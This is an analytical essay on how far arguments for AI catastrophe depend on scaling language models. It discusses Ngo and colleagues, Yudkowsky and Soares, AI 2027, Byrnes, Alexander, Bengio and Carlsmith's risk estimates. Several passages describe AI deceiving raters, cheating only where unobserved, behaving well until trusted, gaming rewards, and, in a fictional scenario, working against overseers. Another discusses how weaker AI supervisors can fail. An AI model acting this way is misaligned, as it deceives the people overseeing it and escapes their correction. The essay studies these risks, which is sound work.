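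People who rate a network's outputs make mistakes. When they hold a false belief, they rate a convincing falsehood above the truth, and a network trained on enough such cases may acquire the goal of convincing people. If it also knows that it is a trained network and what its supervisors tend to notice, it can limit its cheating to cases where nobody will catch it, and punishing the cheating that people do catch teaches it to be subtler. If its goals extend beyond the training tasks, then money, influence, and behaving well until people trust it will all help it achieve them. Hubinger and colleagues described this last strategy in 2019.

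The paper gives small examples of some of these steps. Researchers used human ratings to train a claw to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it looked like it was grasping the ball. In a toy game, an agent learned to collect keys and open boxes while keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it kept collecting far more than it could use.

Ngo and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They showed it the openings of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023, and asked whether each could have been in its training data. It got all ten right. When they removed the dates, it answered six correctly, one incorrectly and three ambiguously. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 understood its situation, because OpenAI may have told it when its training data ended, and recognizing recent news is much easier than recognizing a safety test.

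The argument needs a capable learner and a flawed source of reward, but it does not need large models to keep improving. If AGI turned out not to be a language model, the GPT-4 result would lose most of its relevance, but the claw and the key collector would still matter because neither was a language model. Ngo and colleagues assumed better architectures and training tasks as well as greater scale, and they expected a similar analysis to hold for systems that plan with a learned model of the world. Such planning could make things worse, because an agent that is wrong about what is rewarding would use its better predictions to pursue the wrong thing more competently.

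Their conclusion still depends on AGI coming from roughly these techniques, so it would have little bearing on an AGI whose goals somebody had written by hand. They also say that many of their concepts remain "abstract and informal".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies more heavily on resemblance. He declined to sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about danger, and likens studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that one or two extra years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

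This work relies on what researchers learn from current models also applying to AGI, and it will be less useful if AGI isn't a language model.

### Nobody understands a trained network

Ngo and colleagues call neural networks "effectively black boxes", which means that nobody can formally verify how they will behave. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) when they say that developers grow an AI rather than craft it. Developers know the training procedure and can see all the billions of numbers it produced, but they can't tell from those numbers what the system will try to do in a new situation.

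This argument often appears alongside arguments about scale, but it doesn't depend on the scaling hypothesis. Training is a search for settings that score well, and the people running the search don't need to know why those settings work. One example in the paper by Ngo and colleagues dates from 2002 and doesn't involve large networks. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The circuit it found used radio signals from nearby computers.

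A bigger network is probably harder to read than a small one, so scale can make opacity worse, but it isn't the cause. If large language models stopped improving tomorrow and a quite different learning system overtook them in 2040, its developers would still not know what it had learned from training, unless research on reading networks had caught up by then. Conversely, scaling could lead to AGI while researchers learned to read the networks well enough to spot a bad goal.

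Opacity arises only from machine learning or some other automated search. AGI that people designed piece by piece would avoid it, but few researchers are trying to build that. Opacity removes one way of finding out that a system is safe, but it doesn't make the system dangerous, so the argument for misalignment still requires other premises.

### Capabilities before safety

Gwern was alarmed that nobody had said in advance what GPT-3 would be able to do. He noted that seven months after its release, almost no researcher would publicly predict which abilities a model ten or a hundred times larger would have. He concluded that AI researchers' comments on risk were "meaningless", because the researchers would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. This is a good reason to ignore their reassurance, but it isn't evidence of danger, since people with no working theory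 of progress could overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it.

Gwern thinks agency may be one of the abilities that appear without warning as models grow. A model that learns to predict human writing has to predict people who make plans, and a good enough imitation of a planner can plan. Removing people from the training data might not prevent this. The quickest way to predict a river's course is to treat the river as trying to get downhill, and if a network has to predict thousands of such systems, it may be efficient for it to learn goal-directed reasoning once and use it for all of them. Gwern admits that nobody can say how much data this would take. If models stopped growing, they would stop gaining unexpected abilities from growth, but people could still give the existing models tools and long tasks.

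*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, tells a month-by-month story about the gap between capability and safety. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains models to speed up its own research, and by early 2027 they write code better than any person. By the autumn a model called Agent-4 is making a year's worth of progress every week, and its overseers find signs that it is working against them. In one ending, OpenBrain continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and within a few years the machines kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company stops, returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

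AI 2027 presents its scenario as one plausible course of events, and a scenario can't show that its own steps are likely. In early 2027, OpenBrain's models discover a new kind of memory and a way to reason in internal signals instead of English, so Agent-4 is not just an enlarged language model. The argument therefore needs scaling only to make existing methods good enough to automate AI research, and that research can produce whatever else superintelligence requires.

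That is a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis, and many sceptics haven't addressed it. Someone who says that AGI needs two or three new ideas must also explain why today's methods can't produce a machine that helps to find them. They could reasonably answer that language models may lack good ideas, and that experiments take time and compute however fast the code gets written. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too.

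*AI 2027* also shows how two uses of scaling conflict. If AI systems redesign AI, capabilities will outrun safety, but the resulting systems will resemble today's models less and less. In the story, the new way of reasoning means the safety team can no longer read what the model writes to itself in English, which was its best tool. Anyone who expects rapid self-improvement should therefore expect studying current models to be less useful.

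Amodei holds both views. He reports that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He wants to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He was also responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

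This argument depends on existing methods continuing to improve for about another year, but not on their reaching AGI. The disaster he describes falls well short of extinction. If large models stopped improving this winter, the slowdown he asks for would happen without anyone agreeing to it. He also runs a company that makes its money selling these models, so he has commercial reasons to describe them as powerful and to keep any slowdown modest.

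In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from some critical level. The pauses would then add up to 84 days, compared with the year or two that Amodei said would make a difference. Amodei does call the policy an experiment and a first small step.

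### An argument that claims to need no forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid arguing from scaling curves. They claim that if anyone builds a machine superintelligence with "anything remotely based on current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They decline to say when that will happen or whether language models will lead to it. They argue that some things about the future are easy to predict and others are hard. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will end up.

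Like Hubinger and colleagues, they compare training to evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. A superintelligence, they argue, would likewise want strange things that only happened to coincide with reward during training. Keeping humans alive would almost never be the best way to get those things. The superintelligence would be able to defeat us, and we would get no second attempt, because the first real test of a method that had worked on weaker systems would be on a system strong enough to win.

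None of these steps includes a scaling law, and proof that language models will never get much better would not refute any of the premises. Sable, the machine in the book's fictional scenario, has a long-term memory and doesn't do most of its reasoning in English, so the scenario doesn't rely on a larger copy of an existing chatbot.

But "no forecast of method" is too strong, because the phrase about current techniques is itself a condition on method. It covers nearly anything that people train, but excludes a machine whose goals somebody wrote down and whose workings somebody understood. The argument from sweeteners would not apply to an AGI built that way. So the book does assume that AI will still be built by training, which is much safer to predict than the success of scaling.

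It is harder to make the argument independent of when superintelligence is built. "If anyone builds it" applies at any date, but the argument also assumes that the builders have something like the present understanding of AI, and how much they understand depends partly on how long people have had to learn. That condition will almost certainly hold if scaling works and somebody builds a superintelligence in 2029, but it may not if scaling fails and it takes until 2090. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that understanding has grown much more slowly than capability. That may well be true, but expecting it to continue is a forecast.

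Their policy proposals also assume that superintelligence might come fairly soon. They want governments to halt the race now, monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and outlaw the publication of research that makes AI more efficient. Measures that severe wouldn't make sense otherwise. They needn't think an early arrival is likely, because even a modest chance of such a large danger is enough to justify the measures, and they can fairly say that nobody has ruled it out. Controlling chips also works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. One good idea could make a small computer sufficient, and the proposed restriction on research shows that they recognize this.

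Yudkowsky and Soares's claim therefore holds for the danger of building superintelligence by training, but not for the urgency. Because they leave out the forecast, their argument depends almost entirely on one claim, that the goals training produces will almost always be fatal. The sweetener example shows that training can miss its target, but not that every miss is fatal, so someone could accept everything else in the book and still reject the conclusion in its title. Joseph Carlsmith, by contrast, assigns separate probabilities to timing and each later step in his well-known estimate of the risk, so he can be unsure about all of them and still be worried.

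### Whether the case has come to assume scaling

A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion objected that much of the case for working on AI safety assumes, or relies on other work that assumes, that current methods plus scale are enough. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who himself expects language models to plateau, agreed that this was truer than he would like. But he replied that plenty of people had argued that AI was dangerous before current methods had achieved much, and in some cases before they existed. He named Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell among others, and held that their arguments were sound when they made them and still are.

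The objection fits Aschenbrenner well, and it fits *AI 2027* if scaling only has to get AI to the point of automating research. It fits Ngo and colleagues less well and Yudkowsky and Soares hardly at all. Byrnes is right that an older argument doesn't come to depend on a premise just because later writers add it. That doesn't show the older arguments were sound. The earlier writers said little about what training does to a system's goals, and those who relied on an intelligence explosion still need to answer Thorstad.

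Returning to the older arguments also means giving up an estimate of timing. Turing and Wiener could say that machines might one day escape our control, but not whether that was a problem for their own decade or a later century. A government deciding whether to restrict chips this year needs a rough idea of when, and the newer writers turned to scaling to provide one.

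## Arguments about risk if language models fall short

If the sceptics are right that language models will never become generally intelligent, AGI will have to wait for an algorithm that nobody has written yet. The danger might shrink, because people would have longer to prepare and the new kind of AI might be easier to control. It might also grow, if the new AI is more ruthless than a language model and arrives when fast computers are already plentiful. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the older arguments for worry are still sound, has made the most detailed case that the danger would grow.

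### Byrnes's case for staying worried

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) emphatically denies that a plateau in language models would prove the worriers wrong. He thinks it obvious that somebody will eventually build transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. He reasons that brains run on some algorithm, so computers could run a similar one, perhaps a hundred times faster and in enormous numbers of copies. If today's models lack something essential, he thinks a later AI will have it.

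The writer Venkatesh Rao had argued at length that a model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body could be. Byrnes answers that people will then build AIs with robot bodies, and that Rao stopped just where he should have started discussing the risk. Sarah Constantin, in a post called *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*, accepted that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default and that giving it human values is very hard. She disputed only that it would come soon and through scaling. Byrnes thinks she should have picked a different title. (The title is fair enough if a doomer is someone who expects to die of this personally, but her premises are hardly reassuring for her grandchildren.)

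Byrnes sorts the ways of building transformative AI into six classes, A to F, ordered by their distance from today's models. A and B are language models, with A closest to the view that scale is enough. C is much broader, and some of its systems might behave more like the goal-seeking agents of the older arguments than like chatbots. D and E are further away still. E includes learning algorithms like those of the brain, which has networks of neurons but not the deep networks that engineers build. Byrnes thinks E is the most likely, and he gives little weight to A, B or C and almost none to F. The boundary between D and E matters little to him, because the kind of AI he fears could come from C, D or E.

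That AI would be built around reinforcement learning. It would learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions, and use it to compare plans and choose whichever one it had learned to value from past rewards. He calls his version "brain-like AGI". It would use the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent science from scratch and complete long projects, but it wouldn't copy anybody's brain or necessarily have human drives.

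In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to the 2023 post withdrawing the word "plateau". Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since each new version of the program Stockfish easily beats the last, but they still won't take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine would stay at 50 per cent however good its chess became. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things forever while staying bad at others that transformative AI requires.

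The correction makes his view more precise, but also harder to refute, because a rising benchmark score no longer counts against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also complained that the scaling hypothesis is hard to refute. Byrnes does name an ability he thinks language models will continue to lack. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that they can't keep building new ideas on top of their own earlier ideas for months or years. Most of what a model knows is in its weights, the numbers set during training, and anything it works out while working on a task has to fit into the limited text it can read at once. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would use it better than a model could. Somebody could test this prediction. Models have improved a good deal since February, so his examples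 may become outdated sooner than his theory.

### Why learning from people's text might be safer

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be more dangerous than a language model because it would acquire its abilities differently. During pre-training, a language model learns to produce the words it sees come next in a given context. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) points out that brains don't do this. Hearing a sentence doesn't move the listener's mouth, and people imitate others only when something makes them want to.

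He uses invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. A model with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing the proof. Text prediction raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, training on human ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. The total improvement is 49.5 factors of ten, of which text prediction supplies 47 and the later training 2.5. There is some evidence for a split like this. He told Shapira about a paper in which the model that a reasoning model was trained from could usually find, within a thousand attempts, the answers that the reasoning model got at its first. He added that outside researchers may not know what the companies' best methods can do.

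A model that mostly imitates people also picks up some of their motives. People who are kind in ordinary life are rarely waiting for a chance to betray everyone, and a model that imitates them probably isn't either. A brain-like AGI, by contrast, would observe kindness without becoming kind. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts learns where the ice cream is and how long it takes to get some, but watching Ahmed doesn't make them want to queue. In the same way, an AGI could learn exactly how kind people behave, and what kindness gets them, without caring about anyone.

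The system's goals would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. Programs have often raised their scores in ways their designers didn't intend. One that learned to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Penalties for bad behaviour don't solve the problem because, as Ngo and colleagues argued, they also reward not getting caught.

This explains why Byrnes would be "slightly less concerned" if plain language models were enough for transformative AI. When Shapira pressed him for a number, he put his probability of doom at 90 per cent, with caveats about what such a number means. He is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. One reason is that programmers will write an AGI's drives directly, whereas evolution could influence what people want only through the drives it gave them. Byrnes also takes most people's concern for others as evidence that some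 reward function produces kindness. He is trying to work out what that function is, and says nobody knows yet.

Other people draw more comfort from language models than Byrnes does, because a language model understands an instruction much as a person would and can write out its reasoning in English. Even Shapira, who shares most of Byrnes's pessimism, said in the interview that he had expected any capable agent to pursue its task without limit, but that coding agents had changed his mind by doing hours of useful work and then stopping for the next instruction.

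The safety advantage of learning from text may not last if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks, which recent progress has increasingly relied on. Human raters can't distinguish a model that is nice from one that will be nice only until betrayal benefits it, so, in Byrnes's account, their ratings favour both equally. Reinforcement learning on tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and he thinks this makes the second kind of model more common.

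He extends the argument to language models that never stop learning. If a data centre full of them spent a century inventing new sciences, they would have no human text about those sciences to imitate. He thinks changes to the models would then have to be selected by their results, and that each round of selection would dilute the original niceness a little more. He doubts that anyone can make language models learn in this way, but told Shapira that if they could, "you can choose alignment or capabilities, but not both."

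Byrnes's argument is weakest in assuming that the next method will not use imitation. A company that already owned a good language model would have good reason to attach a better planner to it instead of training a new system from scratch, and the result might keep some of what the model had learned about how decent people behave. Byrnes has reasons for expecting the next method to drop imitation entirely, but he keeps part of his theories about what powerful AI requires secret to avoid helping anyone build it, so outsiders can't check that part of the argument.

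If he is right, the added danger of a new method could still offset the benefit of the extra time. For example, if the failure of scaling halved the chance of AGI by 2045, but the new method doubled the chance that AGI would end in catastrophe, the risk by 2045 would not change.

### How many minds a data centre could run

Companies can keep buying computers while a necessary algorithm is missing, so the "computing overhang" that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described would keep growing until somebody found the algorithm.

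A rough calculation shows how large the overhang might already be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put the power capacity of Colossus 2, then the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Suppose that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking:

$$\frac{946{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.4\ \text{kW per chip}} \approx 676{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

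Suppose also that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that an algorithm as good as the brain's would need that many to think at human speed. Each chip could then run one human-equivalent mind, and the data centre could run roughly 700,000. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 2.8 million people working 40 hours a week.

The least certain number is how much relevant computation a brain does. Estimates differ by several factors of ten. Memory may be the tighter limit. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would fill several hundred of today's chips. Byrnes guesses that what a brain stores would fit on one chip, and is almost sure it would fit on fewer than a thousand.

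| Assumption | Minds running at once |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations a second per mind, one chip each | about 700,000 |
| Chips reach only 30 per cent of their full speed | about 200,000 |
| 10¹³ operations a second per mind | about 68 million |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind | about 6,800 |
| Each mind needs the memory of 1,000 chips | about 680 |

Copies with identical memories could share chips, which would raise the last figure. But Byrnes's AGI keeps learning as it works, so its copies would soon differ.

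Somebody would also have to train the first AGI. Thirty years of human experience at 10¹⁵ operations a second comes to about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what Epoch estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Colossus 2 could perform that many in 23 minutes if the work divided perfectly among its chips, but training would take longer because a learner has to master some things before others. Byrnes guesses that training an AGI to adult level would take a couple of weeks.

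The calculation assumes that the new algorithm would run well on chips designed for today's networks, which it might not. It also assumes that companies will keep buying chips. If language models failed to become AGI and also disappointed customers, investment would fall and the old chips would gradually wear out. The overhang would be largest if language models earned a lot of money for decades without becoming generally intelligent.

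So an AGI that arrives late could start with a population the size of a city. This makes decisive power easier to gain and mistakes harder to correct in time, but it doesn't affect whether the minds would want to do harm.

If one chip is enough to run one human-level mind, it would also be very hard to keep anyone from using the algorithm. On these assumptions, someone with eight chips could run eight such minds, and eight chips is few enough to escape the monitoring that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

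### Whether the new method would arrive suddenly

The overhang is most dangerous if the algorithm goes from useless to excellent before anyone reacts. But algorithms usually improve in small steps. Deep learning improved through many changes to initialization, optimizers and architecture, most of which helped only a little. Paul Christiano has long argued that someone will build a mediocre version of any powerful technology before anyone builds a good one. Investors would notice the mediocre version, competitors would copy it, and governments would have some warning.

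Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years earlier. But he gives a few examples of simple ideas that took a surprisingly long time, including wheels on suitcases, and he expects AGI to be another. He thinks getting from the first impressive version of the new method to superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and he told Shapira that the method could go from obscurity to "radical superintelligence" in a year or two, or even less.

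One of his reasons is that the design of the brain has to fit into the human genome, along with the designs for everything else in the body, so it can't be very complicated. People have built rockets and trillion-dollar companies with brains whose design has hardly changed since their ancestors lived on the African savannah. He also thinks that a language model gets human-level knowledge easily, by copying, and then has trouble going further. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would take a long time to reach human level and then pass it easily, as the program AlphaZero did when it taught itself chess and Go. He says that slow progress at that stage would need a cause, and he can't see one.

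The genome limits how long the recipe can be, but it is little evidence of how hard the recipe is to find or how well half of it would work. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in a perfect simulation, but nobody has a perfect simulation of a company or a laboratory. An AGI that had to learn from real customers and real chemistry would have to wait for customers to respond and reactions to run. These seem like plausible bottlenecks, so Christiano's small steps are more likely than Byrnes's jump. However, a process that looks gradual to researchers can still be over before a parliament has passed a law, and the overhang would make it shorter.

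Byrnes's position doesn't depend on a sudden jump. If a brain-like AGI arrived over ten years instead of one, people would have more chances to catch its faults, but they would still need a reward function that worked.

### How long the search might take

Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors of *AI 2027*, addresses sceptics who think that the need for a new method puts AGI too far off to worry about. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he argues that they could be right about the method and still have little time. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. If the last breakthrough was *T* years ago, the usual version of the rule gives:

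$$P(\text{another within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. The rule therefore gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally big advance within nine years of 2026 and a 25 per cent chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an advance of that size within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. He notes that people who expect AGI from language models alone often expect it in three to five years as well.

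He also thinks the next method would catch up quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they wouldn't have to repeat that work. While scaling works, the big companies have no reason to gamble on something else. If scaling stopped working, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while they tried the alternatives that researchers had already proposed. Progress would then resume from wherever language models had left off, at about the same rate.

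The same formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the next advance as big as the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the next one as big as deep learning takes more than 48. A sceptic can cite these longer waits as fairly as others cite the shorter ones. The estimate also depends heavily on the size of any advance that AGI still needs. If it needs an idea as basic as the neural network, which is about seventy years old, the chance of that idea arriving doesn't reach 25 per cent for about 23 years.

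A big advance also might not lead to AGI. If the next breakthrough on the scale of the transformer had one chance in three of doing so, the 25 per cent chance within three years would fall to about 8 per cent. Alexander could reply that he expects the search to go faster than Lindy's law predicts, because there are far more AI researchers than in 2017 and AI systems will soon be helping them. He may be right, but some problems remain unsolved despite a great deal of effort. Researchers have known for decades that people plan at several levels of detail at once, but according to Byrnes, nobody has got reinforcement learning to do it well.

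Alexander's claim that the right idea may already be "lying around" is therefore the weakest part of the essay. Byrnes would also reject the smooth continuation, since he expects a jump. But the essay still shows that anyone who infers "AGI is decades away" from "AGI needs a new method" must explain how new the method has to be and why nobody will find it soon. The essay doesn't discuss whether the new AI would be dangerous, so it bears on the timing step of the argument but not on misalignment.

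### Whether the new method could be safer

An unknown method would not necessarily be worse than a language model. When a reader asked Byrnes why an unfamiliar algorithm shouldn't turn out to be easier to control, he explained that he was comparing language models with the kind of AI he expects next, in which reinforcement learning is much more central, rather than with a complete unknown. Someone with no idea what comes next has no particular reason to share his extra alarm or to feel reassured.

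Some researchers are trying to design the next method to be safe. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would generate theories that might explain observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would keep several theories wherever the evidence allowed more than one, so that it didn't become confident too early.

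People could use such a system to help with research, or to guard against other AI systems. As a guard, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high. The Scientist AI would not seek to protect itself or gain resources, since instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have goals.

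Gwern's point that competition turns tools into agents applies here too. Anyone who has a very good predictor can ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, take that action, and repeat. The guard also protects only those who install it. And a network trained to predict may still have goals, particularly if it has to predict people who have them. Still, Bengio's proposal shows one way the failure of scaling could lower the risk. If language models stall for fifteen years, researchers have that much longer to make a design like his good enough to use.

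### Which safety work would survive a change of method

Liron Shapira compared language models to aeroplanes and a later, more powerful AI to rockets. Byrnes liked the comparison because expertise in aeroplanes helps only somewhat with rockets, and a rocket's heat shield is useless on an aeroplane. He worries that work on components of the next kind of AI is already appearing in public, and that most people ignore it because it doesn't improve language models.

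Much current safety work shapes a model's character. Developers describe how it should behave, train it on good examples, and have people rate its answers. These methods favour some of the habits the model picked up from text, and a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from them. Byrnes argues that a brain-like AGI would have no such habits to choose between, so most of this work wouldn't transfer. Research on faulty rewards and wrongly learned goals, most of which predates chatbots, would become more important.

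He also doubts that weaker, trusted AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Suppose an AGI has spent six months building up a company. A supervisor can't tell whether one of its decisions is sensible without knowing what the AGI has learned, but learning all of that would change the supervisor too, and it may no longer deserve the same trust. This is a serious objection to random spot checks. It is less serious for a supervisor that only looks for theft, hacking or attempts to copy the AGI elsewhere, because these are easier to recognise from outside.

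| Safety work | If developers extend language models | If AGI is a brain-like learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping character through text and ratings | Useful, less so as reinforcement learning grows | Mostly lost |
| Reading the model's reasoning in English | Useful while it reasons in English | Probably lost |
| Tools for examining a network's insides | Useful | General techniques may transfer, but findings about particular models won't |
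| Research on faulty rewards and wrong goals | Useful | More important |
| Weaker AI supervising stronger AI | Useful | Doubtful if both keep learning |
| Computer security and safe testing | Useful | Useful |
| Limits on very large training runs | Useful | Little use if a few chips are enough |

The last row matters most to governments. Byrnes thought that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 would probably help if AGI was going to be a language model. If AGI was going to come from outside class C, he thought a pause would probably backfire, because researchers who couldn't build bigger models would put more effort into finding better algorithms. He would rather researchers stopped publishing ideas that bring AGI closer, though he doesn't expect that asking them to would gain much time. But language models help researchers write code and run experiments, so holding the models back might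 also delay the next method. Byrnes sees considerations on both sides and isn't very confident about the balance.

He also noticed that many safety researchers thought AGI was at least 50 per cent likely to come from outside class C, yet worked as though it was bound to be a language model. His charitable explanation is that the language-model route is more urgent and easier to work on. Having less time to prepare and existing systems to experiment on justifies putting most of the effort there, but not all of it. Reward functions and secure testing are worth studying whichever method produces AGI, and someone who doubts the scaling hypothesis has more reason than most to fund them.

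## Numerical estimates: how much the risk falls when scaling is taken away

How far a doubt about scaling should reassure anyone depends on three numbers. One is the chance, *p*, that scaled-up existing methods will be enough for AGI. The others are the risk of catastrophe if they are enough, *r*₁, and the risk if they aren't, *r*₂. The total risk is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely each case is:

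$$R = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$$

Suppose somebody thinks scaling has a 30 per cent chance of being enough, and puts the risk at 20 per cent if it is. They then become certain it won't be enough. The table shows how their estimate of the risk changes for four values of *r*₂, all invented for illustration.

| Risk if scaling isn't enough | Total risk before | Total risk after ruling out scaling | Change |
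|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 1% | Falls by 85% |
| 10% | 13% | 10% | Falls by 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | None |
| 30% | 27% | 30% | Rises by 11% |

The people in the top two rows agree about scaling and about how dangerous it would be if it worked. But learning that it won't work would remove most of one person's worry and less than a quarter of the other's, because they disagree about *r*₂. The bottom row fits someone who, like Byrnes, thinks other methods are more dangerous, and who also expects one to arrive within the period.

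Sceptics usually argue about *p* and leave *r*₂ unstated. *r*₂ is the chance that somebody builds AGI by another method within the period, multiplied by the chance that this AGI causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, an *r*₂ of 10 per cent means that another method has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in time. An *r*₂ of 1 per cent means that its chance is only 5 per cent, which is easy to believe for the next ten years but much harder for the next two hundred.

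### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the best-known attempt to fill in numbers like these. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. Each of his probabilities assumes that the premises before it are true.

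| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
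| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 per cent, which Carlsmith rounded to 5. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises.

The scaling hypothesis matters mainly to the first premise. Carlsmith gives that premise a probability of 65 per cent and cites three kinds of forecast alongside it. The first is a model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, which starts from the human brain, extrapolates scaling trends, and puts the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at more than 65 per cent. The other two are figures from the forecasting site Metaculus and a 2017 survey of experts. The experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was over 50 or over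 30 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that scaling is enough to produce APS systems. They are certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 if scaling is enough, and think there is a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Their probability for the first premise is then 65 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's. If they become certain that scaling isn't enough, that probability falls to 30 per cent. With Carlsmith's probabilities for the other five premises unchanged, the risk by 2070 falls from 5.1 to 2.4 per cent.

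That cuts the risk by more than half but doesn't make it negligible. To get below 1 per cent by doubting the first premise alone, a sceptic has to put its probability below 13 per cent. Carlsmith thought that anything under 10 per cent would be "weirdly confident". The premise also requires less than AGI, since a system could have these three properties and still be worse than people at most jobs. Showing that language models won't become generally intelligent therefore doesn't show that they won't become APS systems.

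Changing the method might also change the probability of the third premise. Carlsmith expects it to be hard to remove every tendency to seek power from a system whose objectives come from training, and the failure of scaling needn't affect that difficulty. With the first premise still at 30 per cent, doubling the third probability to 80 per cent would put the risk by 2070 at 4.7 per cent, close to the original estimate. Halving it to 20 per cent would put the risk at 1.2 per cent.

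These figures are all imprecise. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and that using low or high values for the premises gave results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. Dropping the scaling assumption changes the result by less than the variation with mood. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he chose his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later raised to about 4. He differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, which has nothing to do with scaling.

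### What the deadline does to the figure

Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He notes that his main arguments don't depend on when AI arrives, and that a later date would raise his figures. With no deadline, and assuming that APS systems eventually become possible, the probability of the first premise rises to 100 per cent and the risk to 7.9 per cent.

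So a doubt about scaling may postpone the risk more than it removes it. To see how much, suppose that APS systems have the same chance of becoming possible in every year after 2021. A 65 per cent chance by 2070 requires about 2.1 per cent a year, and a 30 per cent chance requires about 0.7 per cent. If the other five premises keep Carlsmith's values whenever the systems arrive, the risk grows as follows:

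| Period ends in | If the first premise is 65% by 2070 | If it is 30% by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 2100 | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 2200 | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 2500 | 7.9% | 7.7% |

People who accept the scaling hypothesis put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than twice the level sceptics do, but the two groups' estimates for 2500 are almost the same. Two people who give estimates of 2.4 and 7.7 per cent may therefore hold the same views and only be assuming different dates.

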